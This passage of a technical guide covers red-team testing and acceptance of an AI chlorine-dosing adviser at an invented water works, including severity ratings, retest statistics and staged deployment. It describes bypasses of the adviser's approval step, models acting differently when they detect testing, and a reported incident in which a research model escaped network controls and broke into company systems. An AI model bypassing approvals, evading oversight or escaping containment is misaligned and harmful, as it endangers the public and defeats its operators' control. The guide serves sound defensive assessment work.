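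Other scoring systems are less suitable. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for software flaws, has a safety measure with only two grades, negligible and present, according to CERT/CC's *Safety*, so a broken arm and the poisoning of a town would get the same score. *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security* (Hollerer, 2022) combines CVSS with IEC 62443 security levels and SILs to rank threats. This could help a plant compare threats to its conventional safety functions, but a language model's safeguard has no SIL to include.

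#### Rating the water works finding twice

The reviewer rates each finding twice, once assuming the other protections work and once assuming they fail too. The first rating covers the plant as the evidence shows it. The second shows how much depends on those other protections, which someone could later remove, misconfigure or attack.

Suppose three of the four successful attempts raised the chlorine dose and one lowered it. The other protection is the controller's upper dose limit.

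| Unapproved change | Dose limit holds | Dose limit also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too high | Marginal: the limit prevents injury, but the approval step has failed | Catastrophic: an overdose could threaten the health of the whole town |
| Dose too low | Catastrophic: pathogens could reach the whole town | Catastrophic: an upper limit never protected against this |

An overdose from a treatment plant is a realistic risk. In April 2007, a malfunction at the plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, released too much sodium hydroxide, or lye, which many utilities add to reduce pipe corrosion. Dozens of residents went to hospital with burns or rashes, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. UPI (2007) reported that a state official said the chemicals could be lethal if swallowed in large amounts. The case supports the grade, but it doesn't predict the injuries from a chlorine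 overdose, because chlorine has different effects.

The overall finding is catastrophic in both ratings because one of the four attempts lowered the dose. A reviewer who considered only overdoses would have rated it marginal while the limit held. CERT/CC advises suppliers whose software has many uses to rate a flaw at least as high as its most severe credible impact. The same rule suits a finding with several possible outcomes.

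The vendor might reply that the plant's chlorine sensor would raise an alarm. That could justify a lower first rating, but the test bench had no water and nobody tested the alarm. On the day of the Spencer accident, MWRA (2007), which supplies Boston, reassured its customers by listing its protections: chemical feeders that continuously monitor the amount they add, duplicate pH analysers and a control room staffed at all times. A reviewer should welcome such a list and ask for test results for each item. WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation* reports that a faulty valve in Oxford, Massachusetts, pushed the water's pH as high as 11 in 2021. Aquarion investigated after a customer reported slippery water and a rash, according to the article.

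If the company adds a minimum-dose limit to the controller and shows that it works, the first rating falls to marginal for both directions. The second rating stays catastrophic, from which the accepting authority can see that the town's safety now depends on two settings in one controller.

### Finding the cause and choosing a fix

The vendor normally looks for the cause, since it has the design records. The reviewer then tests the vendor's explanation. A good explanation accounts for both the failed and the successful attempts. For example, if the vendor blames an unusual phrase but two of the four successful attempts didn't contain it, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

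In the invented case, the vendor finds that the adviser's own software recorded whether an operator had approved a change, and the controller relied on that record. The company now has several options:

- **Remove the permission.** The adviser only recommends doses, as suggested earlier for small utilities, which gives up some of the benefit.
- **Add or move a barrier outside the model.** The controller accepts a change only if the approval comes directly from the control-room screen.
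- **Retrain or reconfigure the model.** This may stop the four known attacks while leaving similar ones open, so it is weak on its own.
- **Change the working procedure.** Staff compare every dose with a chart. This depends on tired people at three in the morning.

The company chooses the second option and adds the minimum-dose limit. The vendor changes its product, and the operator's control engineers change the controller. The reviewer may point out that a proposal does not address the cause, but leaves the design to the vendor and the engineers.

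The retest has to cover the original attacks, new ones aimed at the same weakness, and normal operation. Normal operation is easy to forget, but staff will look for a way around the repaired approval step if it keeps rejecting legitimate changes. The next section covers the statistical question of how many attempts without a bypass are needed to support a claim that the repair worked.

### Closing the finding or passing it on

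The reviewer can close a true bypass if the cause is understood, the fix is in the version that will run at the plant, the retest supports the fix and every objection has a written answer. Findings that turn out to be test faults or expected behaviour can be closed without a repair, but the reason must appear in the register so that nobody later counts them as successful fixes.

If the vendor can't or won't repair the safeguard, the reviewer passes the finding to the accepting authority as residual risk, with both severity ratings unchanged. "Accepted" should be a separate status from "closed", or a later reader may assume the weakness is gone. The reviewer should reopen a closed finding if a new version alters the repaired part, if the AI gains permissions, or if another plant reports a similar bypass.

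### What the finding record must hold

A reader who was not at the tests should be able to understand the decision from the record alone. The entries below continue the invented case.

| Field | Entry at the water works |
|---|---|
| Model and software versions | Exact versions of the adviser, its language model and the controller program, with hashes |
| Permissions | Could read plant data and send dose changes; no access to other pumps |
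| Test environment | Real controller, simulated sensor, no water |
| Testers and access | Names, employer, who paid, hours spent and what they knew of the design |
| Attempts and successes | 200 attempts, 4 successes, none excluded |
| Judging rule | The controller carried out a dose change with no matching approval; written before the test |
| Who judged | A model searched the logs; a person confirmed each success and read a sample of the rest |
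| Other protections | Upper dose limit: not tested. Chlorine alarm: not on the bench |
| Severity | Catastrophic with the limit holding and with it failing; CERT/CC scale |
| Cause, fix and retest | Cause found; fix chosen; retest not yet done |
| Dissent | The vendor's engineer thinks an intruder could not get the access the red team had |
| Status | Open, with the name of the reviewer and the date |

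The entry for other protections needs three possible values: held, failed and not tested. People easily treat an untested protection as one that held. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws in safety arguments includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

Published AI evaluations often omit details about the testers and their access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (fully reported). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, so a well-run evaluation could still score badly. But without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low bypass success rate reflects a strong safeguard or a tester who had only two days and no documentation.

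### Restricting the details while keeping the decision open to audit

A full account of a bypass includes the instructions for repeating it, so the operator can split the record in two. The main record contains every field in the table and describes the bypass by its outcome, rate and consequence. A sealed annex holds the exact inputs and the raw logs.

The red team, the reviewer, the security assessor and the vendor's repair engineers need the annex. The accepting authority and the regulator have a right to it but will usually work from the main record. Other staff, including most of the project team, see only the main record. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it.

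Four measures keep the decision open to audit:

- The main record lists the hash of each file in the annex, so an auditor can detect a later substitution.
- The storage system logs everyone who opens the annex.
- Each decision in the main record points to the evidence behind it by file number.
- A second reviewer with the right clearance opens the annex for a sample of findings and checks that the evidence supports the conclusions.

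The annex shouldn't be in the ordinary maintenance system, which contractors can often read. The operator should keep it as long as the AI runs, since future retests will need the original attacks.

### Reporting the flaw beyond the plant

Other utilities may run the same adviser with the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a flaw could affect several companies' models. Whoever finds the flaw may have to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

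The remedy Longpre and colleagues propose, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can download it or send it to chosen developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies, including CERT/CC and CISA. Trial sessions with security researchers shaped the design, but the team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

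FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, because collecting details of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. Each recipient will still hold a copy. FLARE-AI also does not format reports to meet any particular regulator's requirements, so an operator still has to send its legal notices separately.

A utility should normally send the vendor the full annex first and agree with it on a date for warning other customers. If the vendor does nothing by that date, the utility can take the matter to a coordinating body. The purchase contract should explicitly allow this, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop the utility from warning other utilities.

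### The Civil Infrastructure Platform and Bureau Veritas

Developers often contest an outside laboratory's findings, but the public rarely sees the argument. One exception is the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that maintains a version of Linux for industrial equipment. Bureau Veritas, a testing and certification company, examined it as part of an IEC 62443 assessment. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 SVV-4 testing* (Kumar, 2026) sets out the laboratory's remarks from its penetration test and the developers' replies. The case does not involve AI, but the arguments would be much the same if it did.

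| Finding | Laboratory's position | Developers' reply | Is the reply enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in sudo, which grants administrator rights | The attack failed because of permission settings, which does not prove that the flaw is absent | The installed version is older than the affected ones | Yes, if the published range is right |
| Memory flaw in the Linux kernel | Versions before 6.4.12 are affected; the attack failed | The installed version, 6.1.131, is not affected | No: 6.1.131 comes before 6.4.12 |
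| Network flaw in the kernel | The attack failed | An earlier CIP release already contained the fix | Yes |
| Flaw in OpenSSH, used for remote logins | No success in 30 minutes, but the system counts as affected unless patched | The installed package includes the patch | Yes |
| Administrator login details shown at start-up | The details appear on the screen | Not critical in a reference version; fixed in a later release | Yes, once someone has tested the new release |

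The laboratory was right to distinguish a failed attack from a repaired flaw, because the OpenSSH attack depends on timing and half an hour without success is weak evidence of a repair. The developers were right that a version number alone can mislead. Linux distributors often add a repair to an old version without changing its main version number, so a tester who compares only the main numbers will report flaws that are no longer there.

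The developers' argument about the kernel's memory flaw fails even if its premises are accepted. The system may still be safe, since the flaw could have entered the code after version 6.1. Kumar adds that later CIP kernels contain a fix, but that doesn't show that the version under test is unaffected. An independent reviewer would have kept this finding open and asked when the faulty code first appeared.

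A second document, *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 SVV-3 testing* (Kumar, 2026), covers automated scans. One tool listed four software packages as vulnerable, but the developers rejected this as "not accurate" because the versions were either unaffected or already fixed. They set aside several other suggestions because the software is a reference image, which manufacturers adapt for their own products. Two issues went into a public tracker for further work.

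Kumar wrote both documents for the project, though they list Bureau Veritas as the reviewer. Bureau Veritas concluded that neither set of tests had revealed a critical vulnerability, and it left any further action on the disputed sudo finding to CIP. The developers therefore decided which findings about their own work needed no action. This arrangement is reasonable for a reference version that nobody installs unchanged. But "no further action at CIP's side" leaves open whether the manufacturer needs to act, and a plant that buys the finished product should ask whether the manufacturer has settled that.

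### Disputes and pressure to downgrade

A vendor should be able to contest a finding, because some findings are wrong. It should submit its objection and evidence in writing by a fixed date, and the reviewer should reply in writing. If they still disagree, a second reviewer rates the finding blind. Until that rating is made, the finding stays open at the higher of the two ratings. The vendor can add its dissent to the record, but it can't prolong the dispute until the start date and then ask for the unresolved finding to be decided in its favor.

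Most arguments for a lower rating are legitimate in some circumstances:

| Argument | When it has merit | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "It works only 2 per cent of the time" | When the question is how likely an attack is | Record the rate separately and leave the severity alone |
| "Nobody could get that access" | When the security assessor has confirmed it and the access rules will stay in force | Record it as a condition of operation |
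| "Another barrier would stop it" | When someone has tested that barrier against this failure | Lower the first rating only |
| "You tested a demonstration version" | When the plant's version differs in the part that failed | Test the plant's version |
| "The next release fixes it" | After a retest of that release | Keep the finding open until then |

Pressure on a reviewer is harder to deal with when it isn't in writing. A vendor's manager may phone to say that a "catastrophic" rating will end the project, or the operator's project manager may ask whether the wording could be "more balanced". The reviewer should log each contact and send a copy of the log to whoever hired the panel, which at the water works is the audit committee. Logging does not disadvantage a caller who has new evidence.

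Someone checking the procedure afterwards can look for a typical sign of failure at each step:

| Step | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|
| Freeze | The version field contains "latest", or the log files are newer than the repair |
| Reproduce | "Could not reproduce" appears without a number of attempts |
| Classify | The judging rule is newer than the test, or "expected behaviour" has no document behind it |
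| Rate | The reasons for the rating mention only the success rate, or credit a barrier that nobody tested |
| Find the cause | The explanation repeats the symptom, such as "the model gave an incorrect output" |
| Choose a fix | The change blocks the red team's exact inputs and nothing else |
| Retest | The testers used only the old attacks, or a different version from the plant's |
| Close | The vendor closed the finding, several findings closed just before a deadline, or the dissent field is always empty |

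At the water works, the vendor asks the panel to lower the rating to marginal because the attacks rarely worked and the controller limits the dose. The panel replies that the attacks' success rate doesn't affect severity and that the existing limit doesn't prevent an underdose. It records the vendor's dissent and keeps the finding open. The vendor and the control engineers then install the new approval check and the minimum-dose limit on the test bench, and the red team prepares to attack them.

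## What a clean retest shows

Suppose the red team attacks the water works' repaired system and every attempt fails. How much that proves depends on how many attempts the team made, how much the attempts differed, whether the vendor had seen them before, and whether the AI behaved during the test as it would at the plant.

### How many clean attempts are enough

Chance affects a count as small as the original 4 successes in 200, and the 95 per cent interval around that 2 per cent rate runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

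With no successes at all, the calculation is simpler. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the same formula for testing safety software at nuclear power stations.

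| Clean independent attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | just under 2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The 95 per cent figure means that if the true rate were 2 per cent or more, a run of 149 clean attempts would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

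Ruling out 2 per cent also doesn't prove that the repair did anything. The old rate may have been 0.5 per cent, in which case a useless repair would pass a 149-attempt retest 47 per cent of the time. Ruling out 0.5 per cent takes 598 clean attempts. The red team can get stronger evidence about attacks known to work by repeating each one on the old and new versions. If an attack worked in 12 of 40 repeats before the repair and in none of 40 afterwards, the repair has almost certainly weakened that attack, though other attacks may still work.

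The reviewer should fix the number of attempts beforehand and keep the record of every run. If a system fails on 2 per cent of attempts, a 50-attempt retest will find no failures 36 per cent of the time. A vendor who may take that retest three times, without changing anything, has a 74 per cent chance of at least one clean result. Bishop and Povyakalo write that in nuclear testing, engineers correct the software after a failure and retest it from scratch. The same rule suits an AI product, because clean attempts against an earlier version are not evidence about the current one.

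### Why 200 attempts may count as 19

All these figures assume independent attempts, and red teams rarely produce them. A team usually thinks of a few types of attack and repeats each many times, with small variations. If the safeguard stops an attack once, it will probably stop the next copy too, so the repeats add less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

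effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats of each type, and ρ is the correlation between the results of repeats of the same type. It ranges from 0, where repeats are no more alike than attempts of different types, to 1, where they always give the same result. For ten types with 20 repeats each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19. The upper bound is then close to 15 per cent, ten times the figure for 200 independent attempts.

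| 200 clean attempts, correlation 0.5 | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 types, 20 repeats each | 19 | 15% |
| 40 types, 5 repeats each | 67 | 4.4% |
| 100 types, 2 repeats each | 133 | 2.2% |
| 200 types, 1 attempt each | 200 | 1.5% |

More repeats would hardly help, because with ten types and this correlation the effective sample can't exceed 20, however many attempts the team makes. If the vendor has also switched off the model's randomness, exact repeats should all give the same answer, so 20 of them count as one. The correction is approximate when there are no successes, but it is much more accurate than ignoring the correlation.

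The reviewer can't estimate the correlation from a clean retest, because every result is the same, and has to estimate it from the first round or assume a value. Suppose the first round used ten types with 20 repeats each, and all four successes came from one type. A standard estimate of the correlation is about 0.16, which gives an effective sample of 50 and a bound of 5.8 per cent for a clean retest of the same design. An estimate based on four successes is unreliable, so 0.5 is a reasonable cautious choice. The reviewer should write the value down before the retest, or the vendor will have a reason to argue for a lower one afterwards.

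### Conditions that an attacker breaks

Even a large effective sample supports a claim only about attempts like those in the test. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, IEC 61508 sets five conditions for this kind of statistical testing of a protection system:

- the mix of test inputs matches the mix in real operation;
- test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure;
- the testers can detect every failure;
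- there are more than 100 tests;
- no test fails.

A nuclear protection system can meet these conditions. Engineers know which events should trigger it, such as a failed pump or a loss of coolant, and that it should respond by shutting down the reactor. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. At Sizewell B in England, testers put the final version of the primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence, for which the formula requires 4,603.

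The first condition is the hardest to meet for attacks on an AI system. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that the two input mixes must be identical and shows how one missing input can invalidate the inference. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it routinely stops performing its safety function. The operating history usually won't include that combination. A customer whose plant occasionally produces it will see failures that could not be predicted from years of clean records, and Ladkin notes that a malicious insider who knew the combination could cause almost continual failure.

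An attacker repeats whichever attack works rather than drawing at random from the red team's list. No confidence bound covers an attacker who adapts to the safeguard, or a type of attack that nobody tried. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every AI system its institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time needed to find a general bypass had increased from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is progress, but several hours is not long for someone who wants to damage a water supply.

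Ladkin also describes a developer who had tried to keep its software from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. They found the fault by testing for a dependence the developer had ruled out, and a larger number of ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

#### Cases the vendor has not seen

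The vendor has seen the original attacks, so a retest that reuses them mostly measures how well its engineers tuned the product to block them. The red team should divide the retest into three groups and report each separately:

- **Original attacks.** These check that the known hole is shut.
- **Unseen cases.** The red team writes these, and nobody shows them to the vendor before the retest. Only this group should go into the upper bound.
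- **Adaptive attacks.** The testers study the repair and spend a fixed number of days trying to defeat it. The report gives the days, the testers' skills and the result, because a percentage would mean little.

Unseen test cases can be used only once. If one bypasses the safeguard and the vendor receives it for the next repair, the red team has to write a new one. Writing replacements costs money, and operators often don't budget for it.

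#### When one barrier hides another's failure

Ladkin warns that one failure can mask another. At the water works, a working barrier can also mask a failure, because the team judges an attempt by whether the controller carried out an unapproved dose change. If an attack gets past the approval check but requests a dose outside the new limits, the controller rejects it. The log then shows no dose change, and the team records a clean attempt even though the approval check failed.

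The red team can avoid this by asking only for doses within the limits, or by disabling the limits on the test bench while it attacks the approval check. It then tests the limits separately. Because the limits are fixed rules with no AI in them, a few dozen requests at and around each boundary and a review of the controller's program can show more than thousands of random attempts.

### When the AI can tell that it is being tested

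A confidence bound also assumes that the system behaves the same in testing as in service. A language model, unlike an ordinary controller, might infer that the water is simulated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists awareness of evaluation as one of three main limits on testing a model just before its release.

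Suppose the adviser recognises 180 of 200 attempts as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 20 are evidence about its behaviour at the plant, and they give an upper bound of 14 per cent on its failure rate, instead of the 1.5 per cent calculated from all 200. The reviewer won't know how many attempts the adviser recognised, so no formula can correct the bound.

Testers can reduce the problem in two ways. They can make the test bench as much like the plant as possible, with recorded plant data, the real equipment names and a normal pace of events. They can also assume the model has failed completely and send dangerous requests directly to the controller, as if an intruder had taken over the adviser. The second test doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested, because the model plays no part in it. Being able to test this way is also the best reason for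 putting the approval check outside the model.

### Comparing the bounds with safety integrity levels

The same arithmetic shows how many clean demands it would take to support the failure probability at the top of each SIL's range.

| SIL | Probability of failure below | Clean demands at 95% confidence | Clean demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
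| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At five minutes per attempt, the 95 per cent test for SIL 4 would take 104 days without a break. The lower levels need far fewer attempts. But as explained earlier, a success rate under attack is a different quantity from the one a SIL specifies, so 299 clean attempts do not make a safeguard "equivalent to SIL 2", though a vendor may claim that they do.

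Even without an attacker, the formula for clean retests also doesn't match the definition of a SIL. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the average in that definition mainly measures hardware unavailability and accounts for proof tests and repair times. The formula for clean retests estimates a constant chance of failure at each demand. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) report hearing from assessors about developers who want to "put in the numbers" from operating records and read off a SIL. They write that this generally won't work, because the conditions behind the mathematics don't hold, and that statistics alone are rarely enough. An assessor usually needs to understand the software's design as well.

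### How much credit an AI safeguard should get

In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), process engineers decide how much protection a plant needs by estimating how often a dangerous event would occur with no protection, then dividing by a risk reduction factor for each protective layer. A layer that fails once in ten demands has a factor of 10.

Suppose the adviser would send a dangerously low chlorine dose once a year if nothing stopped it, and the water company will tolerate the resulting harm once in 10,000 years. The protective layers must together reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. The company counts 10 for the minimum-dose limit and 10 for a separately wired chlorine alarm with a trained response. That leaves a factor of 100, which requires an automatic shutdown built to SIL 2. The vendor now offers a second AI model that screens each proposed dose, and asks the company to count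 it as another 10, which would allow a cheaper SIL 1 shutdown. If the company agrees and the screening model is worthless, the town bears ten times the risk the company thought it had accepted.

#### The limit for ordinary control systems

IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for its ordinary control system, which keeps the process running and doesn't have to meet the standard's rules for safety systems. On the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast, Ed Marszal, who has worked on the standard's US committee since 1994, reads out clause 9.3.2, under which the risk reduction claimed "shall be less than or equal to 10". Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that the limit exists because nobody can argue that such a system is more reliable than the minimum for a proper safety function,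 which is one failure in ten demands.

A layer can get credit for a factor of 10 at most, and only if it meets Marszal's conditions. These include a design specific to the hazard, independence from the cause of the event and from the other layers, regular testing, security against tampering, and control over changes. If a failure of the control system started the event, the same system probably shouldn't get credit for stopping it.

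#### The case for no credit

A language model is harder to predict than an ordinary controller, so it would be odd to allow it more than 10. Even the conditions for 10 are hard for it to meet. A screening model built on the same language model as the adviser isn't independent of the cause, and the vendor may update it without the plant noticing. CISA and its partners list model drift as a significant risk of AI in OT.

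Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions, which is stricter than the "not recommended" in some of its software tables. Her reasons are that training data only implies what an AI system should do, engineers can't review the system as they review ordinary code, and it may behave unexpectedly at the worst moment.

Multiplying the factors is risky too. Suppose two software safeguards have each passed 150 independent tests, so each has an upper bound of about 2 per cent on its failure rate. Multiplying the bounds suggests that they fail together at most 0.04 per cent of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo don't assume that software components fail independently, because the same input may defeat both. Their method gives a bound of 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is 25 times higher.

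#### The case for some credit

Lundteigen recalls that engineers said much the same about programmable controllers in the 1980s, when many specialists doubted that these belonged in safety systems. They worried that software was harder to understand than relays, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that it was too easy to change. Programmable controllers now run safety functions around the world, and they report their own faults in ways that relays could not.

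A rule of no credit also gives an operator less reason to pay for a screening model, even a good one. Such a model might detect that a dose within the fixed limits is still wrong for today's water, which a simple limit can't do. Lundteigen accepts that training could prepare an AI system for more situations than its designers first met.

The standards bodies have left the question open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The third part, on application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

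#### What an operator can do now

The history of programmable controllers is a good argument for eventually giving AI safeguards credit. The early objections to those controllers no longer held once engineers had spent years developing restricted languages, certified tools and agreed methods of checking, but AI safeguards don't yet have an accepted equivalent. Until they do, an operator should give an AI safeguard a factor of 1 against deliberate attack, which means no credit. The operator can still install the safeguard and benefit from whatever it stops.

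For ordinary mistakes without an attacker, there is a reasonable case for a factor of up to 10 if the safeguard meets Marszal's conditions, the version is frozen and the tests resemble mistakes that actually occur at the plant. Showing that the tests are independent and realistic is much harder than running enough of them, since 29 independent demands without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10. The 200 attempts that counted as only 19 independent demands would not support even this claim.

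At the water works, the red team tries 30 attack types that the vendor has not seen, ten times each, and none of the 300 attempts gets a dose change through. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same attack type, the effective sample is 55 attempts and the upper bound on the success rate is about 5 per cent, so the retest alone can't rule out the original rate of 2 per cent. The original attacks and five days of adaptive attacks also fail. The panel closes the finding mainly because the controller rejected every unapproved request that the team sent it directly, and because the controller's program shows why. The panel records the 5 per cent bound with its assumptions, and the safety manager gives the vendor's screening model a factor of 1.

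## The acceptance decision, its conditions and its expiry

The panel at the water works has closed its finding on the approval step, but that settles only whether one safeguard works. The operations director, as the accepting authority, must still decide whether the whole system may run at this plant, what it may do there and for how long.

### Why safety and security need separate judgements

The safety assessor assumes that the AI does the worst thing its connections allow, and asks whether people would stay safe. This question is the same whether the cause is an intruder, a software fault or an honest mistake. The security assessor asks whether an attacker could make the AI do that worst thing.

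A system can pass the judgement on security and fail the one on safety, or the reverse. In one system, an intruder could easily take over the adviser, but the town would be safe because the controller's limits would keep every dose harmless. Another system could be impossible to break into and still put the town at risk, if its adviser misjudges muddy river water and its controller has no minimum dose. A combined score could rate both systems as middling and hide what each one needs.

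The two judgements also depend on each other. The safety assessor relies on the controller's dose limits, so the security assessor has to find out who could change them. If the vendor's remote-support account can change those limits, someone who steals the account could widen them before attacking the adviser. The safety assessor should therefore list the protections the plant relies on, the security assessor should check which ones an attacker could alter, and the safety assessor should then reconsider those.

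#### An access lock that delays an emergency override

Sometimes a measure that improves security makes the plant less safe. CISA and its partners give no rule for settling such conflicts.

Suppose the water works has an override that cuts off the adviser and puts the pump on a fixed dose. The security assessor wants the override to require a login, with a 15-minute lockout after three wrong passwords, because an intruder at the screen could otherwise interfere with dosing. The safety assessor works out how much time the staff have to log in. Suppose also that a wrong dose becomes dangerous only after 20 minutes, because a storage tank dilutes short errors. The alarm can take 6 minutes to sound, the control-room operator needs about 5 to understand it, and the pump takes 4 to settle at the fixed dose. That leaves about 5 minutes, which is enough for a 30-second login but not for a lockout,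 which a frightened operator could trigger by mistyping the password.

Industrial security standards support the safety assessor's position here. IEC 62443-3-3, which sets security requirements for whole control systems, provides that access controls must not prevent essential functions and that accounts used for those functions must not lock, even temporarily.

The assessors can often satisfy both concerns by making the override easy to start and harder to reverse. Anyone in the control room can switch to the fixed dose by pressing a button, without logging in, but switching back to the adviser requires a full login and a second person. An intruder who presses the button causes inconvenience but no immediate danger, because the fixed dose is safe for several hours. This works only if the override leads to a safe state. An override that disables a protection, such as one a technician uses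 during repairs, still needs a lock.

If the assessors cannot agree, the accepting authority decides after reading a written opinion from each. The AI stays disconnected until the authority decides. The delay does the company little harm, because the plant already runs without the AI.

### From test bench to limited control

The staged testing that CISA and its partners recommend fits around two tests that industrial buyers already use. In a factory acceptance test, the vendor demonstrates the finished product to the buyer at the vendor's premises before delivery. In a site acceptance test, the buyer checks the installed product with the plant's equipment and network. The table adds entry evidence and stop rules for an AI system like the chlorine adviser.

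| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test bench: simulated plant | A frozen version, and a written statement of what each safeguard should stop | The AI reaches a network outside the bench, or someone changes the version during the test |
| Realistic non-production system: real controllers, recorded plant data | Reviewed findings from the bench, with a repair or a written reason for each serious one | A dose change reaches the pump output without approval, or the AI slows the controller |
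| Factory acceptance test | Retest results for the version on order, and a test script that the operator has approved | The version differs from the one under review, or a safety test fails; the vendor does not ship |
| Site acceptance test: installed, but unable to change doses | The factory test report, a network check and an installed fallback | The fallback misses its time limit, or engineers find a connection that is not in the drawings |
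| Advice-only operation: live data, with a person entering every dose | A signed acceptance for advice only, and staff who have practised without the AI | The AI proposes a dose outside the limits, or staff enter doses without checking them |
| Limited control: approved doses go straight to the controller | Results from the advice period, and a new signature | Any unapproved change, sensor fault or unexpected version; the controller returns to the fixed dose |

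A bypass on the test bench is a result, so testing continues, but a bypass in a later stage stops the test. The operator should write the stop rules before each stage begins and let any member of the shift apply them. Testing should restart only after the reviewer agrees that the cause has been explained.

The factory test can't replace the site test because the vendor's premises don't have the plant's old sensors, crowded network or remote-support connections. CISA and its partners want operators to test how an AI system's delays and its compatibility with existing equipment affect safety, and both depend on the site. They also note that simulated controllers can speed up earlier tests that don't need to model physical effects.

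Advice-only operation needs its own signature, because staff will act on what the AI recommends. In a useful model from NIST, an authorising official may allow a system to run for a short period for testing in its real setting before all controls are in place. The official can limit who uses it and when, require extra logging, and switch off every function that doesn't need live testing.

#### How long the advice period should last

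The conditions the AI meets during a trial matter more than the number of weeks, which is what vendors usually propose. Suppose storms muddy the river four times a year, at random. A one-month trial has about a 28 per cent chance of including a storm, and a three-month trial about 63 per cent. The operator should list the conditions that have to occur, such as a storm, a sensor replacement and a holiday weekend with few staff, and run the trial until they all have. Replaying recorded storms on the non-production system can fill some gaps, though it won't show how staff respond to the AI's advice.

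Human approval is one of the safeguards, but CISA and its partners warn that people may rely on AI too much and lose the skills they need when it fails. The operator can measure how often staff approve bad recommendations by mixing 20 plausible ones into an ordinary shift's work in a simulator. If staff approve 5 of them, human approval fails a quarter of the time against plausible mistakes, and the safety case has to use that figure instead of assuming that people will notice.

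### OpenAI's stage reviews

AI developers have begun to use stages too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the rules in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

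| OpenAI's stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training and tests for good behaviour, automated filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | The same training, tests and filters, plus later investigation of misuse |

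OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026. During an internal security test, a research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. For operators, this means a test bench can itself be dangerous. A water works needs to keep its bench physically disconnected from the working pumps, because a setting that blocks traffic may fail.

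Before staff use a new model for real work, OpenAI replays records of past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. A plant can do the same with a year of its own data. OpenAI also treats the move to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's working systems. The closest equivalent at a plant is the move from the site test to advice-only operation.

The comparison has two limits. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but outside testers examine only the most capable models before public release. OpenAI therefore both builds the model and decides whether it moves to the next stage, which the separation of roles at a plant is meant to prevent. OpenAI also relies less on isolation and more on the model's own good behaviour as the model reaches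 more people. A plant should instead keep its fixed limits in place at every stage.

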